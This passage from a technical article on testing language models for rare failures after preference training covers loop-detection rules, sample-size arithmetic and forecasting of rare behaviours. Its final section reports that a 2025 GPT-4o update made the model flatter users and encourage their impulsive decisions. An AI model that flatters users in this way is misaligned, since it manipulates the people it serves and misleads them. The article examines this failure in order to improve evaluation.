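The share of responses that reach the length cap is easy to measure. De Negri and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. In their main test set, every response labelled as a loop reached the cap, but only 0.1–0.2% of healthy responses did. This is partly true by definition, because they counted a response as a loop only if it continued to the cap. A response that repeated itself for a while and then stopped counted as healthy. If the cap is too low, this measure would also flag good long answers.

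A model can help sort the responses that reach the cap. People who checked the loops labelled by Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with 97–99% of the labels.

Counting known failures won't reveal unexpected ones. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a more open-ended comparison. They gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts, had a language model list the differences between each pair of responses, and grouped the differences that recurred. A judge model then checked the resulting descriptions on 500 other prompts.

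One test compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. The method detected that the fine-tuned model's responses were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. In another test, it detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model sometimes gave repetitive or incomplete answers. But it missed that the Gemma model had learned to assume the user was a woman, because this rarely showed in the responses. Neither test studied preference training, but the same comparison would work for any two checkpoints.

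*Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens, which can reveal changes that the outputs don't show. This could help catch rare failures, although a change in scores doesn't mean that users will see a fault.

### Rules for detecting loops

A common measure of repetition is the share of n-grams, or sequences of $n$ tokens, that have already appeared in the response. Suppose a response consists of a five-token sentence written 20 times in a row. It contains 93 eight-token sequences, but only five are distinct, so the repetition rate is $1-5/93$, or 95%.

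This measure misses some obvious loops. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations. The list was mostly correct up to number 47, but the model then gave "Volans" for each of the remaining 41 entries. Since the number changes on every line, few long sequences of tokens repeat exactly. Their detector therefore removes the list numbers before comparing lines.

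*LoopGuard* (2026) and *EMO* (2026) also give explicit thresholds for stopping loops during generation. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to choose training examples for the byte-level model.

| Source | Rule for a loop or bad sample | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lazaridis and colleagues | The response ends with the same 5–40 tokens at least three times in a row, or contains four identical consecutive lines, ignoring list markers | On 81 outputs that people checked, 88% of detected loops were real, and the detector found 82% of real loops |
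| *LoopGuard* | Fewer than 20% of tokens are distinct and the compression ratio is below 0.12, with further checks that the repetition persists | Moderate changes to the thresholds gave similar results |
| *EMO* | After 4,000 tokens, the rate of new tokens stays below 0.10, relative to a baseline, in three windows of 200 tokens | Found 97% of degenerate outputs in a calibration set, with no false alarms |
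| Zhang and colleagues | At least 10% of eight-token sequences are repeats, or the response has other signs of repetition or reaches the cap | No reported accuracy |

These thresholds determine whether a single response counts as a loop, not how many loops a model may produce and still be fit for release. Suitable thresholds depend on the length and kind of text, because the share of distinct tokens naturally falls as a text gets longer and code repeats itself more than prose does. A developer should check any rule on a sample of the model's own outputs before relying on it.

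### Prompts and settings that bring out failures

Loops can be common with one kind of prompt or setting and rare with others. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, the worst combination of model and prompt produced loops in seven of eight attempts. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* when it reasoned before answering, but in none when it didn't.

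A useful test set would therefore include long lists as well as short questions, code, mathematics and open-ended requests. It would also need to vary four conditions:

- **Temperature.** Greedy decoding can expose loops that random sampling would escape, while a higher temperature brings out more stray foreign words. Developers should also test the exact settings they plan to release.
- **Response length.** A cap of 100 tokens hides anything that goes wrong later. With longer limits, the larger Gemma models sometimes spent thousands of tokens correcting themselves about a fact they couldn't recall.
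- **Number of turns.** Some models change language or miss an ending only after several exchanges, so single questions are not enough.
- **Language.** The test should include every language the developer plans to support, and prompts that mix languages.

Penalties on repeated tokens can hide one fault during testing and cause another. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a strong penalty made one Gemma model output programming commands that don't exist, because the penalty applied to correct commands it had already used. In 22 of 30 attempts at one coding task, the output became increasingly garbled and ran to the length limit. Testing with and without the penalty would reveal both problems.

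Three temperatures, two length limits, three conversation lengths and six languages make 108 combinations. If a developer divides 6,000 responses equally among them, each combination gets about 56. Even if none of the 56 responses for a combination fails, its true failure rate could still be about 5%.

### How many samples are enough

If a fault affects a share $p$ of responses, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain no example of it is

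$$(1-p)^n$$

For a fault in one of 2,000 responses, 1,000 samples miss it 61% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes

$$n=\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-1/2000)}\approx 5{,}990$$

samples, or about 6,000. As a rule of thumb, the required number is $3/p$. A service that handles a million requests a day would show this fault to users about 500 times a day.

Showing that preference training made a rare fault more common takes many more samples than finding one example. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6% at the 5% significance level, a test needs about 750 responses from each model. Detecting a rise from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000 with the same reliability takes about 47,000 from each.

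The calculation assumes that every sample uses a new, randomly chosen prompt. Suppose the fault affects 5% of the responses to 1% of prompts, which is still one response in 2,000 overall. With one response to each of 6,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the fault is 95%. With 60 responses to each of 100 prompts, it is only 62%, because the 100 prompts may not include an affected one. New prompts are therefore more useful than more responses to the same prompts for discovering that a fault exists.

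Failure rates do vary this much between prompts. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, drew 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens from a small Qwen3.5 model for each of 20 ordinary English prompts. They counted Chinese characters and words that appeared at least three times in a row:

| Output contains | Lowest rate for a prompt | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word at least three times in a row | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
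| A Chinese character | 1 in 290 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 10 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a triple word, a tester would need about 3,800 responses to the prompt with the highest rate and 166,000 to the one with the lowest. Not every match is a fault. For example, the prompt that produced the most Chinese characters asked about a mascot in Tokyo, and Japanese uses many of the same characters.

### Forecasting failures that the test didn't show

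Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate failure rates over more prompts than a test includes. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that the model's response would show a given behavior. They then examined how the highest of these probabilities grew as they tested more prompts.

If $p$ is a prompt's probability of producing the behavior, its score is

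$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Take a simplified example with two points instead of ten. Among 1,000 test prompts, the worst makes the model loop in 1% of responses, and the worst in a typical group of 100 does so in 0.1%. Between these two points, $-\log p$ falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. On a straight line, it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

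| Number of prompts | Expected loop rate for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 12.9% |

So even if no prompt in a test makes the model loop more than 1% of the time, the results can still predict that some users will find a prompt that often makes it loop.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

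In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a specific text or keyword, which takes one pass through the model to compute. Loops have no single text to score, so a developer would have to sample repeatedly from every prompt. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, with 100 or 500 responses per prompt. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one-half.

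Applying the method to broken text is still a proposal. It might take the least compute for missed endings, because one pass over a complete response gives the probability that the model will not choose the end-of-turn token at the end. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. If the test has no Korean prompts, the forecast can't account for failures in Korean.

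Developers can also make rare failures more common in order to study them. Xun and colleagues compared ways to generate examples of a rare behavior that resemble the ones the model produces naturally. Instructions and other methods that need little compute gave unrepresentative examples. Fine-tuning the model on real examples did better, but only after about a million runs of the model. Asking a model to repeat itself may therefore produce many loops that don't resemble its accidental ones.

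### Why the usual measurements can look good

The DPO loss can improve while the model gets worse, because the loss depends only on the margins between existing responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply. Stopping at the lowest loss on held-out pairs did not select the best checkpoint.

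Reward accuracy has the same blind spot, so it can reach 100% even if the model never ends its own responses.

Short-answer benchmarks often check only a letter or a number. If a model correctly answers "B" and then writes the user's next question, the scoring software may score only the "B" and give full marks. A short token limit can also cut off the response before a loop begins.

Judge models evaluate whole answers, but a win rate barely changes when failures are rare. If one response in 2,000 breaks down and loses every comparison, the win rate falls by at most 0.05 percentage points. Controlling for length doesn't help. At that failure rate, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would produce no broken responses 67% of the time, and the 433 prompts that Shi and colleagues used would produce none 81% of the time.

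### Two changes that OpenAI's tests missed

A change in a model's behavior can go undetected by a large set of tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. This case differs from degenerate output after DPO because the text was well formed and the training was reinforcement learning with several reward signals.

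According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

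Loops and missed endings are easier to count than flattery, but a developer still has to test for them and decide in advance what result would stop a release. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over concerns about behavior even when other measurements looked good.

Later that year, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors, a smaller change that no evaluation or training curve revealed (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). Responses with a "Nerdy" personality setting made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the mentions. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with that setting as without it, a difference that an overall average would hide. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training that personality, but it had already started training GPT-5.5,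 which also picked up the habit.
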